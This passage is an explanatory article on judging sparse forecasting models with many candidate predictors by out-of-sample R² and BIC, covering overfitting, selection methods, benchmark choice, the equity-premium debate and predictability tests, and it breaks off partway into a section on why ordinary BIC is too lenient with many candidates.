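# Out-of-sample R² and information criteria for comparing sparse forecasting models with many candidate predictors

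## What is being compared, and how is each score computed?

Forecasters use out-of-sample R² and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) to compare models when they have a short series to predict and many variables that might help. A central bank that forecasts quarterly inflation, for example, may have thirty years of data from its current policy regime and hundreds of published economic series that it could use as predictors. Variable-selection methods reduce these to a few, but different methods pick different predictors, so the forecaster has to decide which result to trust. Out-of-sample R² measures how much more accurate a method's forecasts are than a simple average, on data that the method has not used. BIC measures how well a model fits the whole sample, with a penalty for each predictor.

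### The predictive regression

Both scores apply to the same kind of model, a linear regression of the target on variables known one period earlier:

$$y_t = \alpha + \beta_1 x_{1,t-1} + \dots + \beta_p x_{p,t-1} + u_t, \qquad t = 1, \dots, T.$$

Here y is the target, the x's are the p candidate predictors a method may choose from, and u is the part of the target that none of them predicts. To forecast several periods ahead, the forecaster can regress the later value of the target directly on today's predictors. Pesaran and Smith (2024), in *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns*, point out that this avoids having to forecast the predictors too, which is hardly feasible when there are many.

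The methods compared here produce sparse models, which give nonzero coefficients to only a few of the candidate predictors. A dense model keeps all or most of the candidates, many with small weights.

A made-up example, used throughout, has T = 120 quarterly observations and p = 60 candidate predictors. The split point is m = 60, so the first 60 quarters form the first estimation sample and the last 60 are for evaluation. Real problems are often harder. In *Model Selection in High Dimensional Linear Regression using Boosting with Multiple Testing*, Kapetanios, Sarafidis and Ventouri (2026) choose from 200 candidates to forecast quarterly US inflation, and from 245 to explain just 31 annual observations of US air emissions.

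### Why not use every candidate?

Ordinary least squares chooses the coefficients that minimise the residual sum of squares (RSS), which is the sum of the squared errors left after fitting. Once there are as many coefficients as observations, the model will generally fit every observation exactly, so the RSS is zero. With more coefficients than observations, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit perfectly, and they give different forecasts. The running example has 61 coefficients (60 slopes and an intercept) but only 60 quarters of data at its split point.

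The trouble starts well before that limit. Suppose that the predictors and the errors are independent draws from normal distributions, and that the errors have variance σ². A regression on p predictors, fitted to n observations, then has an expected squared error on the next observation of

$$\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{1}{n}\right)\frac{n-2}{n-p-2}, \qquad n > p+2.$$

With all 60 candidates and all 120 quarters, this is 2.05σ², about twice the unavoidable error. It rises to 4.4σ² with 80 quarters and 8.6σ² with 70. Three predictors fixed in advance add little error, giving 1.07σ² even with 60 quarters.

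The 60 candidates might contain enough information to make up for this. Under the same assumptions, even with all 120 quarters, they would have to explain just over half of the target's variance for the full regression to forecast better than the average of past values. Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2017), in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso*, write that in their experience a share of 50% is rare for noisy observational data and 20% may be more typical. For financial returns, they would consider even 2% huge.

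The ordinary in-sample R², which is one minus the RSS over the target's total variation about its mean, does not reveal any of this. Two models are nested if setting some of the larger model's coefficients to zero gives the smaller one. Least squares on the larger model can always choose those zeros and match the smaller model's RSS, so the larger model's RSS cannot be higher. In-sample R² therefore never falls when a predictor is added, even a useless one. R-bloggers' *Random thoughts on econometric models with (pure) random features* (2019) shows that k predictors of pure noise on n observations have an average R² of about k/n. Sixty useless candidates would thus appear to explain about half the variance of the 120 quarters.

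This is overfitting, where the coefficients fit chance patterns in the sample that will not recur. Selecting only the few predictors that look good in the sample does not prevent it. If all 60 candidates were useless and the forecaster tested each at the 5% level, three would appear significant on average. The statistician David Freedman described the problem in 1983 using 100 observations and 50 predictors, all random numbers, and it is now called Freedman's paradox.

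Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2010), in *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox*, repeated the exercise with 40 observations and 20 noise predictors. They used a stepwise procedure with a common software default, which admits a variable if its p-value is at most 0.15. The nominal 95% confidence intervals for the selected coefficients contained the true value, zero, only 42% of the time. In a further simulation, they included one real but weak predictor with a coefficient of 0.05. When the procedure selected it, the average estimate was 0.168, more than three times the true value. A weak predictor tends to be selected only when chance has inflated its estimated coefficient, and the forecast then gives it too much weight.

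### How the selection methods work

For each model size k, **best subset selection** looks for the k predictors with the lowest RSS. With 60 candidates, there are 34,220 possible models of size three and more than a billion billion of all sizes. Hastie and colleagues report that statisticians long thought the problem could not be solved with more than 30 or so candidates, until newer optimisation methods made it solvable with hundreds or even thousands.

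**Forward stepwise selection** starts with no predictors and at each step adds the one that lowers the RSS most, given those already in the model. With 60 candidates, reaching a three-predictor model takes only 60 + 59 + 58 = 177 regressions, but the result need not be the best model of that size.

**The lasso** minimises the RSS plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. The penalty sets some coefficients to exactly zero and shrinks the rest towards zero. Best subset and forward stepwise fit the predictors they select by ordinary least squares, without shrinkage.

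Methods for selecting predictors differ in how much they overfit. Hastie and colleagues compare them by their effective degrees of freedom, which measure how closely the fitted values follow the observed ones. For k predictors fixed in advance, this number is k. For the lasso, it equals the expected number of selected predictors, because shrinkage offsets the effect of the search. For best subset and forward stepwise, it can be much greater than k, so a three-predictor model chosen from 60 candidates may have far more than three effective degrees of freedom.

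All three methods require a choice of either the size k or the penalty λ. Forecasters often make this choice by cross-validation, which repeatedly leaves out part of the sample and predicts it from the rest, or by an information criterion. A study can therefore use information criteria such as BIC both to set k or λ and to score the models.

**Selection by multiple testing** stops by a significance test instead. In the one-covariate-at-a-time procedure (OCMT), the forecaster runs a separate regression for each candidate and keeps every one whose t-statistic is larger in absolute value than a critical value. Pesaran and Smith give that value as

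$$c = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{0.05}{2p^{\delta}}\right),$$

for a nominal 5% test, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function and δ is a constant of at least one. The threshold rises with the number of candidates, to make up for the number of tests. With 60 candidates and δ = 1 it is 3.34, against the usual 1.96. A single predictor would have to explain about 9% of the target's variance to pass on all 120 quarters, and about 16% to pass on the first 60. In some versions further rounds follow, in which the forecaster tests the remaining candidates alongside those already selected.

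OCMT can select a candidate that has no predictive value of its own if it is closely correlated with one that does. Boosting with multiple testing (BMT), the sequential procedure of Kapetanios and colleagues, is meant to prevent this. At each step, it adds only the candidate with the largest t-statistic to the regression, then retests all the others, stopping when none passes.

In their emissions data, BMT selected only one series, building permits in the Midwest. OCMT selected that series and nine more, mostly other measures of housing activity. After allowing for the control variables included in every model, eight of the nine had a correlation with the Midwest permits above 0.91 in absolute value. As the authors say, this overlap does not prove that the extra series were useless, but those series can have added little.

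### The pseudo-out-of-sample exercise

To see how a method would have forecast quarter 61, the forecaster uses only data from quarters 1 to 60. They run the whole selection method on these data, including the choice of k or λ, and estimate the coefficients of the predictors it picks. They then put the quarter-60 values of those predictors into the equation to forecast quarter 61. The historical-mean benchmark for the same quarter is the average of the target over quarters 1 to 60. The forecaster compares both forecasts with the actual value and records the two errors.

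The forecaster then moves to quarter 61 and repeats the procedure to forecast quarter 62. The last forecast, made at quarter 119, is for quarter 120. This gives 60 errors for the method and 60 for the benchmark. The exercise is "pseudo" because data for all 120 quarters were available from the start.

Forecasters differ in which past quarters they use to estimate the model at each date. An expanding window includes every quarter so far. A rolling window has a constant length and drops the oldest quarter whenever it adds a new one. With a fixed window, the forecaster estimates the model only once.

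| Window | Quarters used to forecast quarter 61 | Quarters used to forecast quarter 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Expanding | 1–60 | 1–119 |
| Rolling | 1–60 | 60–119 |
| Fixed | 1–60 | 1–60 |

*The cost of ensembling* (2025), a study of retail forecasting, notes that most practitioners favour the expanding window, especially when series are short, because it uses the full history. The running example also uses an expanding window. A rolling window makes more sense when data are plentiful or when old data may mislead. In *A Comparison of High-Dimensional Variable Selection Procedures for Electricity Spot Price Forecasting*, Grivas, Mandrup and Sauri (2026) use a rolling window of 731 days. They move it forward one day at a time through four years and refit a separate equation for each hour of the day, about 35,000 fits per method in each market. Thirty years of quarterly data are too few for that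 many fits, and with a rolling window of 60 quarters, the running example would always have at least as many candidates as observations.

Choosing where to split the sample involves a similar trade-off. In short series, a long estimation sample leaves few forecasts to evaluate, while a short one can give erratic fits (*Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts*, 2022).

### Choosing, estimating and testing

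Choosing a model, estimating it and testing it are separate steps that can use different data. Pesaran and Smith note that when coefficients drift over time, the full history may be best for choosing the predictors, while a shorter, more recent window is better for estimating their coefficients. The test data should not have been used to choose or estimate the model.

That rule is easy to break. In their inflation application, Kapetanios and colleagues repeat both selection and estimation at each of 36 forecast dates, as a forecaster at the time would have had to. With only 31 years of data in the emissions application, they select the predictors once on the full sample and re-estimate only the coefficients before each test period, so the years they forecast also helped to pick the predictors. They say that these comparisons are conditional on the full-sample selection. The errors are probably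 smaller than those a forecaster at the time would have made.

The same problem can arise when choosing among methods. If a forecaster tries ten methods on the held-back quarters and keeps the best one, those quarters no longer provide a clean test of it, because they were used to choose it. *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (2025) therefore divides the held-back period in two, using forecasts for 1980 to 1999 to choose the model's design and later ones, up to 2024, to test it. In the running example, an even split would leave 30 quarters for choosing and 30 for testing.

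Repeating the selection at every date also means that the errors reflect the performance of the method rather than of any one model, because the method may pick different predictors in each of the 60 quarters. When Kapetanios and colleagues forecast average inflation over the next two quarters, BMT selected 1.06 predictors on average, so the number selected must have varied between dates.

### The two scores

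Write ŷ for the method's forecast and ȳ for the historical-mean forecast of the same quarter. Out-of-sample R² is

$$R^2_{\text{OOS}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}(y_t-\hat y_t)^2}{\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}(y_t-\bar y_t)^2}.$$

For a model with k estimated coefficients, fitted once to the full sample, BIC is

$$\text{BIC} = T\log\!\left(\frac{\text{RSS}}{T}\right) + k\log T.$$

A higher R² is better, as is a lower BIC. Suppose that over the last 60 quarters the squared errors add up to 57 for the method and 60 for the historical mean. Out-of-sample R² is then 1 − 57/60, or 5%. Suppose also that the method, run on all 120 quarters, picks three predictors and has an RSS of 100, compared with 120 for an intercept alone. With four coefficients, its BIC is 120 log(100/120) + 4 log 120, or about −2.7. The BIC for the intercept alone is 4.8, so the three predictors do better on both scores in this example.

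The first score uses only the errors from quarters 61 to 120, and each error comes from an equation fitted to earlier data. The second uses the errors from all 120 quarters, the same quarters used to estimate the coefficients.

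## What does out-of-sample R² measure, and is zero the right bar?

A method's out-of-sample R² depends on how much of the target's variation the predictors would explain if the forecaster knew the true coefficients, and on how much accuracy the forecaster loses by estimating them from the data available at each date. In a short sample, this loss can exceed the gain from the predictors, so useful predictors can have a negative R². Zero is the right bar for deciding whether the forecasts beat the mean, but it is too high for deciding whether the predictors contain information about the target.

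### The benchmark in the denominator

The usual formula became standard through research on the equity premium, the stock market's return in excess of a safe short-term interest rate. Welch and Goyal (2007), in *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, and Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, compared each model with a historical mean recalculated at every forecast date. Ordinary R² lies between 0 and 1 in the sample used to fit a regression. The out-of-sample version has no lower limit, as Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023) point out in *The out-of-sample R²*, because a model can be worse than its benchmark by any amount.

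Other papers use the same name for scores with different denominators, and the choice can matter a lot. Suppose inflation averaged 2% over the first 60 quarters and was 3%, 1%, 4% and 4% in the next four. A model's forecasts for those four quarters were 2%, 2%, 3% and 2%, so its squared errors add up to 7.

| Benchmark forecast | Sum of squared benchmark errors | Out-of-sample R² |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all past quarters, updated each quarter | 9.9 | 29% |
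| Mean of the four test quarters | 6.0 | −17% |
| Zero | 42.0 | 83% |

The mean of the test period is a demanding benchmark because it has the smallest sum of squared errors of any constant forecast, and no forecaster could have known it in advance. *Global Persistence, Local Residual Structure* (2026) uses it for a panel of quarterly investment data, with a separate mean for each test year. For four independent observations with variance σ², the squared deviations add up on average to 3σ² around their own mean and 4σ² around the true mean. Even a forecaster who knew the true mean would therefore have an R² of about −33% on such data.

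Zero is a much easier benchmark to beat than the historical mean when the target has a positive average. Welch and Goyal report that the annual equity premium averaged 4.85% from 1872 to 2005, with a standard deviation of 17.79%. Forecasting 4.85% every year, without any predictors, would have given an R² of about 7% against zero. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (2025) uses zero to avoid the noise in an estimated mean. Its appendix repeats the analysis with the historical mean, and the scores are generally lower.

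All methods tested on the same outcomes have the same R² denominator, so changing the benchmark cannot change their ranking. It does change their scores, and sometimes the signs, so scores from papers with different benchmarks are not comparable.

A forecaster who uses the historical mean still has to decide how far back it should go. Campbell and Thompson average returns from 1871, even when the predictor series starts decades later. This favours the benchmark, but they argue that a forecaster at the time would have had the same advantage.

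### What estimation costs

Take k predictors fixed in advance, with stable coefficients and errors of variance σ². For simplicity, suppose that the predictors are uncorrelated with one another. At date t, the forecaster has t observations. The estimated slope on predictor j then has a variance of about σ²/(t·v), where v is the variance of that predictor. The forecast multiplies the error in the slope by the predictor's distance from its mean, and the average square of that distance is v. The two v's cancel, so each slope adds about σ²/t to the expected squared error. The intercept adds another σ²/t:

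$$E(y_{t+1}-\hat y_{t+1})^2 \approx \sigma^2\left(1+\frac{k+1}{t}\right).$$

The historical mean has only one estimated coefficient, but it explains none of the target's variance, σ²_y, so its expected squared error is about σ²_y(1 + 1/t). The population R², written ρ², is the share of that variance the predictors would explain with the true coefficients, so σ² = (1 − ρ²)σ²_y.

With an expanding window, the forecaster makes one forecast at each date from m to T − 1. The sum of 1/t over those dates is close to log(T/m), so k slopes add about kσ² log(T/m) to the sum of squared errors. Dividing by the benchmark's errors, and ignoring the small cost of estimating the mean itself, gives

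$$E\left(R^2_{\text{OOS}}\right) \approx \rho^2-(1-\rho^2)\,\frac{k\log(T/m)}{T-m}.$$

In the running example, log(120/60)/60 is 0.0116, so each useless predictor lowers the expected score by about 1.2 percentage points.

| Predictors fixed in advance | Expected score if all are useless | Population R² needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.2% | 1.1% |
| 3 | −3.5% | 3.3% |
| 5 | −5.8% | 5.5% |
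| 10 | −11.6% | 10.4% |

These approximations are slightly optimistic for short samples. Under the exact formula for normally distributed predictors, used earlier for the regression on all 60 candidates, five useless predictors score −6.4%. Any five predictors would need a population R² of 6.0% to break even.

The expected score also depends on the split point. A model with five useless predictors has an expected score of −7.7% if the evaluation starts after 30 quarters, but −4.8% if it starts after 90. If the model and the mean are both estimated on a rolling window of w quarters, each useless predictor lowers the expected score by about 1/w, wherever the evaluation starts. With a 60-quarter window, the expected score for five useless predictors is −8.3%.

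A score from the running example therefore describes forecasts based on less data than the forecaster has now. The average loss of accuracy per predictor, 0.0116, is what we would expect from a single sample of about 87 quarters. A forecaster who uses all 120 quarters to forecast quarter 121 loses only 1/120, or 0.0083, per predictor. If the relationship is stable, the next forecast should be somewhat better, relative to the mean, than the past score indicates.

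Guo and Wachter (2026), in *Forecast-Agnostic Portfolios*, derive the same result for a single predictor of stock returns. Their rule of thumb is that expected out-of-sample R² equals the population R² minus 1/t. With t = 240 months of data, a predictor has to explain about 0.4% of the variance of monthly returns just to forecast as well as the historical mean.

*A new decomposition approach to modeling financial returns* (2026) forecasts returns with linear regressions fitted to a rolling window of the latest 400 observations. With that window, estimating each predictor's coefficient lowers out-of-sample R² by about 0.25 percentage points. Over 487 forecasts, the regressions' out-of-sample R² was below zero for every number of predictors tried. This does not establish that the predictors were useless, since weak predictors could easily add less than 0.25 points each.

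### The cost of searching

The formula does not apply when the forecaster chooses the k predictors by searching through many candidates. A useless predictor that is selected adds σ²/t times its squared t-statistic to the expected squared forecast error, and the search selects predictors with large t-statistics.

Suppose all 60 candidates are useless and independent. In a large sample, their t-statistics behave like 60 draws from a standard normal distribution. The squared t-statistic of a predictor fixed in advance averages 1. The largest of the 60 squared t-statistics averages about 6.8, and the three largest add up to about 16 on average. In this simple case, 16 is also the effective degrees of freedom of best subset selection with three predictors. A method that always picks the best three would score roughly −18% in the running example, compared with −3.5% for three useless predictors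 fixed in advance.

A method that can select no predictors may do far better. When it selects none, its forecast is the historical mean, so it does no worse than the benchmark. A useless candidate would rarely pass the OCMT threshold of 3.34, and by the same calculation the expected out-of-sample R² would be about −0.8%.

The difference is smaller when some candidates are strong predictors, because the search then tends to find them and their estimated coefficients depend less on chance. In that case, a high threshold can also exclude predictors that would have improved the forecasts. No general formula based on k alone covers all of these cases.

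### Unusual observations

The accuracy lost by estimating the coefficients also depends on how the predictors' values are spread across observations. *Designing for Prediction* (Tipton, 2026) works this out for leave-one-out validation, which predicts each observation from a regression fitted to all the others. This method suits data on people or schools better than quarterly data, where it uses later observations to predict earlier ones, but it allows an exact treatment of unusual observations.

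The leverage of an observation, h, is the weight of its own outcome in its fitted value. It is high when the predictors take unusual values. In a least-squares regression with p predictors and an intercept, the leverages add up to p + 1. Estimation error adds σ²h/(1 − h) to the expected squared error for an observation left out of the fit. For two observations with leverages of 0.5, the added error is σ² each. If the leverages are 0.1 and 0.9 instead, the total leverage is the same, but the added errors are 0.11σ² and 9σ².

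Tipton summarises this in a design efficiency factor, D*. It is the estimation cost under perfectly even leverage divided by the actual cost, so it equals 1 at best. For n observations, expected out-of-sample R² is then

$$E(R^2_{\text{OOS}})\approx\frac{n\psi-1}{n-1}, \qquad \psi=\rho^2-\frac{(1-\rho^2)(p+1)}{(n-p-1)D^*}.$$

Setting this to zero gives the smallest population R² with which a regression can be expected to match the mean:

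$$\rho^2_{\min}=\frac1n+\left(1-\frac1n\right)\frac{p+1}{(p+1)+(n-p-1)D^*}.$$

With 120 observations and five predictors, the minimum is 5.8% if leverage is even, close to the 5.5% for the expanding window. The minimum rises to 10.3% if D* is 0.5.

In Tipton's simulations, the approximation was accurate unless there were nearly as many predictors as observations. When there were at most half as many coefficients as observations, its median absolute error was 0.029 with 30 observations and 0.001 with 600.

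Tipton applies the formulas to a study that predicted people's sociability from their smartphone use. A regression on 100 of the 1,821 available variables, for 620 people, had a D* of only 0.35, because most of the variables were very skewed. The regression needed a population R² of at least 36% to be expected to beat the mean. The 95% confidence interval for the population R² was 7% to 20%, and the leave-one-out R² was −17%. The variables were therefore informative, but the least-squares predictions were less accurate than the mean.

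Transforming each variable to have a normal distribution raised D* to 0.96, cut the required R² to 17%, and raised the leave-one-out score to 0.4%. Ridge regression, which keeps all the predictors but shrinks their coefficients towards zero, scored 7.9% even on the original variables. Quarterly data could have the same problem if many series take extreme values in the same few quarters, as they might in a financial crisis.

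Zevallos and Rubesam (2026), in *Finite-sample properties of the Campbell and Thompson out-of-sample R²*, study forecasts made in time order. According to Tipton, they derive the expected score for rolling and expanding windows, also approximating the average of a ratio by the ratio of the averages. They do not examine uneven leverage, and Tipton has not extended the leave-one-out results to their setting.

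Tipton compares out-of-sample R² to statistical power. The population R² measures how strongly variables are related and does not change with the sample size. The expected out-of-sample R² measures how much of that relationship a forecaster can exploit with a given amount of data. In the smartphone study, the 1,821 variables together explained an estimated 22% of the variance in sociability, but ridge regression explained only 8.8% out of sample.

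### The equity-premium dispute

The difference between useless predictors and poorly estimated ones is central to the debate about whether stock returns can be predicted. Welch and Goyal tested the best-known predictors of the equity premium, such as dividend–price ratios and interest rates, on data up to 2005. They found that most had predicted poorly for 30 years, both in and out of sample. Much of the earlier evidence of predictability depended on the years up to the oil shock of 1973–75. They concluded that the models would not have helped an investor time the market.

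Campbell and Thompson replied that an investor would not have used the regressions unaltered. In the early 1930s, for example, the estimated coefficient on the earnings–price ratio was negative, contrary to theory, and produced a poor forecast. They therefore set a coefficient to zero whenever it had the wrong sign, and the forecast to zero whenever it was negative. These restrictions almost always raised out-of-sample R² and never lowered it. For forecasts based on valuation ratios, monthly R² ranged from −0.66% to 0.32% without restrictions. When they took the coefficients from a theoretical model instead of estimating them, it ranged from 0.24% to 0.97%.

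Part of this improvement may have little to do with the theory. Guo and Wachter find that capping forecasts helps nearly as much as ruling out negative ones. Either restriction reduces the noise from estimated coefficients.

Newer predictors have not done much better. Goyal and colleagues extended the exercise to 46 predictors in 2024. In Guo and Wachter's replication, slightly more than half had a negative out-of-sample R², and only five had a full-sample t-statistic above 2. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) finds that only one of the individual predictors it tests, the dividend–price ratio, performs robustly out of sample.

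Guo and Wachter argue that we should expect such scores even if the predictors are real. They estimate that the average predictor has a population R² of 0.14%. With an average of 500 months of data, estimation error lowers the expected score by 0.20 percentage points, making it negative. In their simulations, real predictors with constant coefficients had negative scores on average. Campbell and Thompson (2005) had already found in *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample* that a real, stable predictor can easily do badly for a long period.

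Estimation error does not fully explain the poor predictions, however. It shrinks as data accumulate, so it should do the most damage early in the evaluation period. Welch and Goyal found that the models predicted poorly late in the sample, which is more consistent with relationships that had changed or had never existed. They accept that full-sample tests are more powerful when the model is correct and stable, but they value out-of-sample results because these can reveal when it is not.

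### Testing accuracy and testing predictability

The Diebold–Mariano test can be used to test whether a model's forecasts are more accurate than a benchmark's. At each date, the forecaster subtracts the model's squared error from the benchmark's. The test statistic is the average difference divided by its standard error. The average difference is positive exactly when out-of-sample R² is positive, so the test cannot show that a model with a negative R² is more accurate than the benchmark.

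The usual normal critical values can be wrong for this statistic when one model nests the other, as any regression with an intercept nests the historical mean. If the extra coefficients are zero, their estimates approach zero as the sample grows and the two forecasts become the same, so both the average difference and its variance shrink towards zero. Welch and Goyal avoid the problem by taking critical values from 10,000 simulated series without predictability. With a rolling window of constant length, estimation error does not vanish, so the Diebold–Mariano test can compare the forecasts as actually made, including that error.

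The Clark–West test has a different purpose. It is a test of whether the larger model would forecast better if its coefficients were known, or, in the words of Pincheira Brown (2022), in *A Power Booster Factor for Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, a comparison of "population Mean Squared Prediction Errors". If the predictors are useless, estimating their coefficients only adds noise, which makes the model less accurate than the mean. Clark and West estimate that noise by the squared difference between the two forecasts and subtract it from the model's squared error:

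$$f_t=(y_t-\bar y_t)^2-\left[(y_t-\hat y_t)^2-(\bar y_t-\hat y_t)^2\right].$$

The forecaster averages f over the evaluation period and divides the average by its standard error. A result above 1.645 is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test.

Multiplying out the squares gives a simpler expression:

$$f_t=2\,(y_t-\bar y_t)(\hat y_t-\bar y_t).$$

This is positive when the outcome and the model's forecast are on the same side of the historical mean. A model can therefore pass if its forecasts tend to move in the right direction, even if they move much too far, which lowers out-of-sample R².

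Suppose in the running example the squared errors add up to 60 for the historical mean and 61.5 for the model, so out-of-sample R² is −2.5%. The squared differences between the two forecasts add up to 16, so the Clark–West terms add up to 60 − 61.5 + 16 = 14.5, an average of 0.24. If their standard deviation is 1.03, the standard error is 0.13 and the test statistic is 1.8. The model passes the Clark–West test at the 5% level, although its forecasts were less accurate than those of the historical mean.

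The two results are compatible because the forecasts contained information but were too far from the mean. If the forecaster had halved every difference between the model's forecast and the mean, the sum of squared errors would have been 56.75 and out-of-sample R² would have been 5.4%. However, the right amount of shrinkage is harder to choose in advance than in hindsight.

Tipton's smartphone example shows the same pattern. The least-squares predictions from 100 variables scored −17%, but their correlation with the outcomes was 0.24. They ranked people sensibly but exaggerated the differences between them.

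Campbell and Thompson acknowledge Clark and West's point that the expected out-of-sample R² is negative when nothing is predictable, so even a score of zero is weak evidence of predictability. They do not adjust for this because they want to know which forecasts were better. A forecaster choosing a method to use has the same reason to keep zero as the bar. A significant Clark–West result is a reason to look for a less noisy way to use the predictors, perhaps by selecting fewer or shrinking their coefficients.

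Some tests use the full sample to check whether including a predictor improves forecasts by more than the error in estimating its coefficient worsens them. Clark and McCracken (2009), in *In-Sample Tests of Predictive Ability*, developed them because a variable can have significant predictive content even when the available data are too limited to estimate its effect precisely enough to improve forecasts.

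None of these tests removes the sampling error in the score. Tipton notes that a regression exactly at the break-even point will beat the mean in only about half of samples.

### When a small gain matters

Whether a positive score is large enough to matter depends on what the forecasts are for. Campbell and Thompson work this out for an investor who divides money between stocks and a safe asset, and who cares about the mean and variance of returns. They compare R² with the square of the Sharpe ratio, S, which is the average excess return on stocks divided by its standard deviation. Using the predictor raises the investor's average excess return by a proportion of

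$$\frac{R^2}{1-R^2}\cdot\frac{1+S^2}{S^2}\approx\frac{R^2}{S^2}.$$

In their monthly data since 1871, the Sharpe ratio (S) was 0.108, so S² was about 1.2%. The smoothed earnings–price ratio, which averages earnings over ten years, had an out-of-sample R² of only 0.43%, but using it would raise the average excess return by 0.43/1.2, or about 36%. For an investor with a risk aversion of three, the gain would be about 1.7 percentage points a year.

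The investor takes more risk to earn this gain, and the formula leaves out trading costs. It also treats the predictor's R² as known, though a measured value of 0.43% could be partly luck. Campbell and Thompson use the same comparison to warn against high scores, because a monthly R² of several percent would imply profits too large to be believable.

A forecast can also have a low R² and still get the direction of change right more often than not. Zhang (2026), in *A Quadratic Link between Out-of-Sample R² and Directional Accuracy*, shows that with a random walk as the benchmark, expected R² depends on the square of the forecaster's edge in predicting direction. If price changes are normally distributed around zero, and the chance of getting the direction right does not depend on the size of the change, the best attainable R² is (2/π)(2q − 1)², where q is the share of correct directions.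 That maximum is 0.6% when q is 55% and 2.5% when q is 60%.

An investor may profit from a predictor with a negative out-of-sample R². If a model forecasts a return of 3% and the actual return is 1%, its squared error is larger than that of a forecast of zero, but an investor who bought stocks because of the forecast would still have made money. Guo and Wachter built portfolios that use each of the 46 predictors to decide when to hold more or less in stocks, without forecasting the size of the return. On average, these portfolios earned 0.16% a month more than their exposure to the market would explain, with a t-statistic of 4.6. The correlation between the predictors' portfolio results and their out-of-sample R² was only 0.2 to 0.3.

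An inflation forecaster usually cares about the size of the error, so out-of-sample R² is a more suitable measure. An R² of 5% means that the model's root mean squared error, a measure of the typical error, is about 2.5% lower than that of the historical mean. If the historical mean's error was 1 percentage point, the model's would be about 0.975 percentage points.

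## What does BIC measure, and what changes when there are many candidates?

BIC approximates how probable the observed data are under a model, averaged over the values its coefficients might take. Its usual form treats every possible model as equally likely before seeing the data. With 60 candidate predictors, almost all of these models are large, so BIC's penalty is too weak to keep useless predictors out. The extended BIC (EBIC) adds a penalty for the number of models the forecaster could have chosen. It selects far fewer useless predictors but misses more of the real ones.

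### Where the penalty comes from

Let θ stand for the coefficients of a model M, and π for a prior distribution over their possible values. The marginal likelihood of the model is

$$p(y\mid M)=\int p(y\mid\theta,M)\,\pi(\theta\mid M)\,d\theta.$$

In a large sample, the likelihood has one sharp peak, at the least-squares estimates. The width of the peak in each direction is proportional to 1/√T, so with k coefficients the integral is roughly the height of the peak times T^(−k/2), times a factor that does not depend on T. Taking logs and multiplying by −2 gives

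$$-2\log p(y\mid M)\approx-2\log p(y\mid\hat\theta,M)+k\log T.$$

If the errors are independent and normal, the first term on the right is T log(RSS/T) plus a constant that is the same for every model. Dropping the constant leaves the earlier formula, BIC = T log(RSS/T) + k log T. Gideon Schwarz derived the criterion in 1978. The approximation also drops terms that do not grow with T, such as the prior density at the estimates, and these terms can still matter with 120 observations.

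Half the difference between two models' BICs approximates the log of the ratio of their marginal likelihoods. In the earlier example, the model with three predictors had a BIC of −2.7 and the model with only an intercept had 4.8, so the data are about exp(7.5/2), or 43, times as probable under the three-predictor model. That would be good evidence if the forecaster had picked those three predictors in advance.

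The Akaike information criterion (AIC) has a lighter penalty because it has a different aim, which is to estimate forecast error:

$$\text{AIC}=T\log\!\left(\frac{\text{RSS}}{T}\right)+2k.$$

Estimating k coefficients lowers the RSS by about kσ², because the estimates fit some of the noise. It also raises the total squared error on T new observations with the same predictor values by about kσ². The penalty of 2 per coefficient accounts for both effects.

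This argument too relies on a large sample. A small-sample version, AICc, adds a further charge:

$$\text{AICc}=\text{AIC}+\frac{2K(K+1)}{T-K-1},\qquad K=k+1.$$

K counts the error variance as well as the coefficients. Counting the variance adds the same amount to every model's AIC or BIC, but it changes this correction by different amounts for models of different sizes, so it affects the comparison. With 120 quarters, the correction is 0.5 for three predictors and 10.4 for twenty.

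### The bar for one more predictor

Adding a predictor lowers the RSS by an amount that depends only on its t-statistic in the larger regression. If that regression has k coefficients, BIC changes by

$$\Delta\text{BIC}=\log T-T\log\!\left(1+\frac{t^2}{T-k}\right).$$

Adding a predictor lowers BIC when its t² is larger than about log T. In the running example, log 120 is 4.79, so the t-statistic must be above 2.19 in absolute value. For AIC the threshold is √2, or 1.41.

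A useless predictor has about a 2.9% chance of passing the BIC threshold, so BIC is somewhat stricter than a 5% significance test. But if all 60 candidates are useless and independent, 1.7 pass on average, and the chance that at least one passes is about 83%. With AIC, 9.4 pass on average.

BIC's threshold for adding a predictor is lower in shorter samples. A forecaster who uses BIC to choose predictors at the split point has only 60 quarters of data, so the threshold is 2.02 and about 2.6 useless candidates pass on average. The threshold rises so slowly with sample size that it would reach 3.34, the OCMT threshold for 60 candidates, only at about 70,000 observations.

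### Consistency and efficiency

A criterion is selection-consistent if, when the true model is among the candidates, its probability of choosing that model approaches one as the sample grows. BIC is selection-consistent when the number of candidates is fixed. A real predictor's t-statistic grows in proportion to √T and eventually passes BIC's threshold, while a useless predictor's t-statistic does not grow and the rising threshold eventually excludes it. AIC is not selection-consistent, because its threshold stays at 1.41 and each useless predictor has about a 16% chance of entering however large the sample. Some ways of choosing by out-of-sample errors are also consistent.

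A criterion is asymptotically efficient if, in large samples, the model it chooses forecasts as well as the best candidate model, even if none of the candidates is true. Leeb (2008) recounts in *Evaluation and selection of models for out-of-sample prediction* that BIC is efficient when the true model has a finite number of predictors, and AIC is efficient when it has infinitely many. In a small sample, either can do better, depending on the sample size and the unknown coefficients.

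Leeb also studies models with a tenth, a half or even nine-tenths as many coefficients as observations. AIC, AICc and BIC can all be seriously misleading about how well such models forecast. With 120 quarters of data, a dense model with 30 or 40 predictors falls within that range, while a three-predictor model is well below it.

### Why more candidates make BIC too lenient

Chen and Chen (2008), in *Extended Bayesian information criteria for model selection with large model spaces*, call ordinary BIC "too liberal" when there are many possible models. This happens because BIC compares marginal likelihoods directly, which amounts to giving every model the same prior probability. With 60 candidate predictors, there is one model with no predictors, 60 with one, 34,220 with three and about 10¹⁷ with thirty. Equal priors therefore give far more total probability to the sizes with more models.

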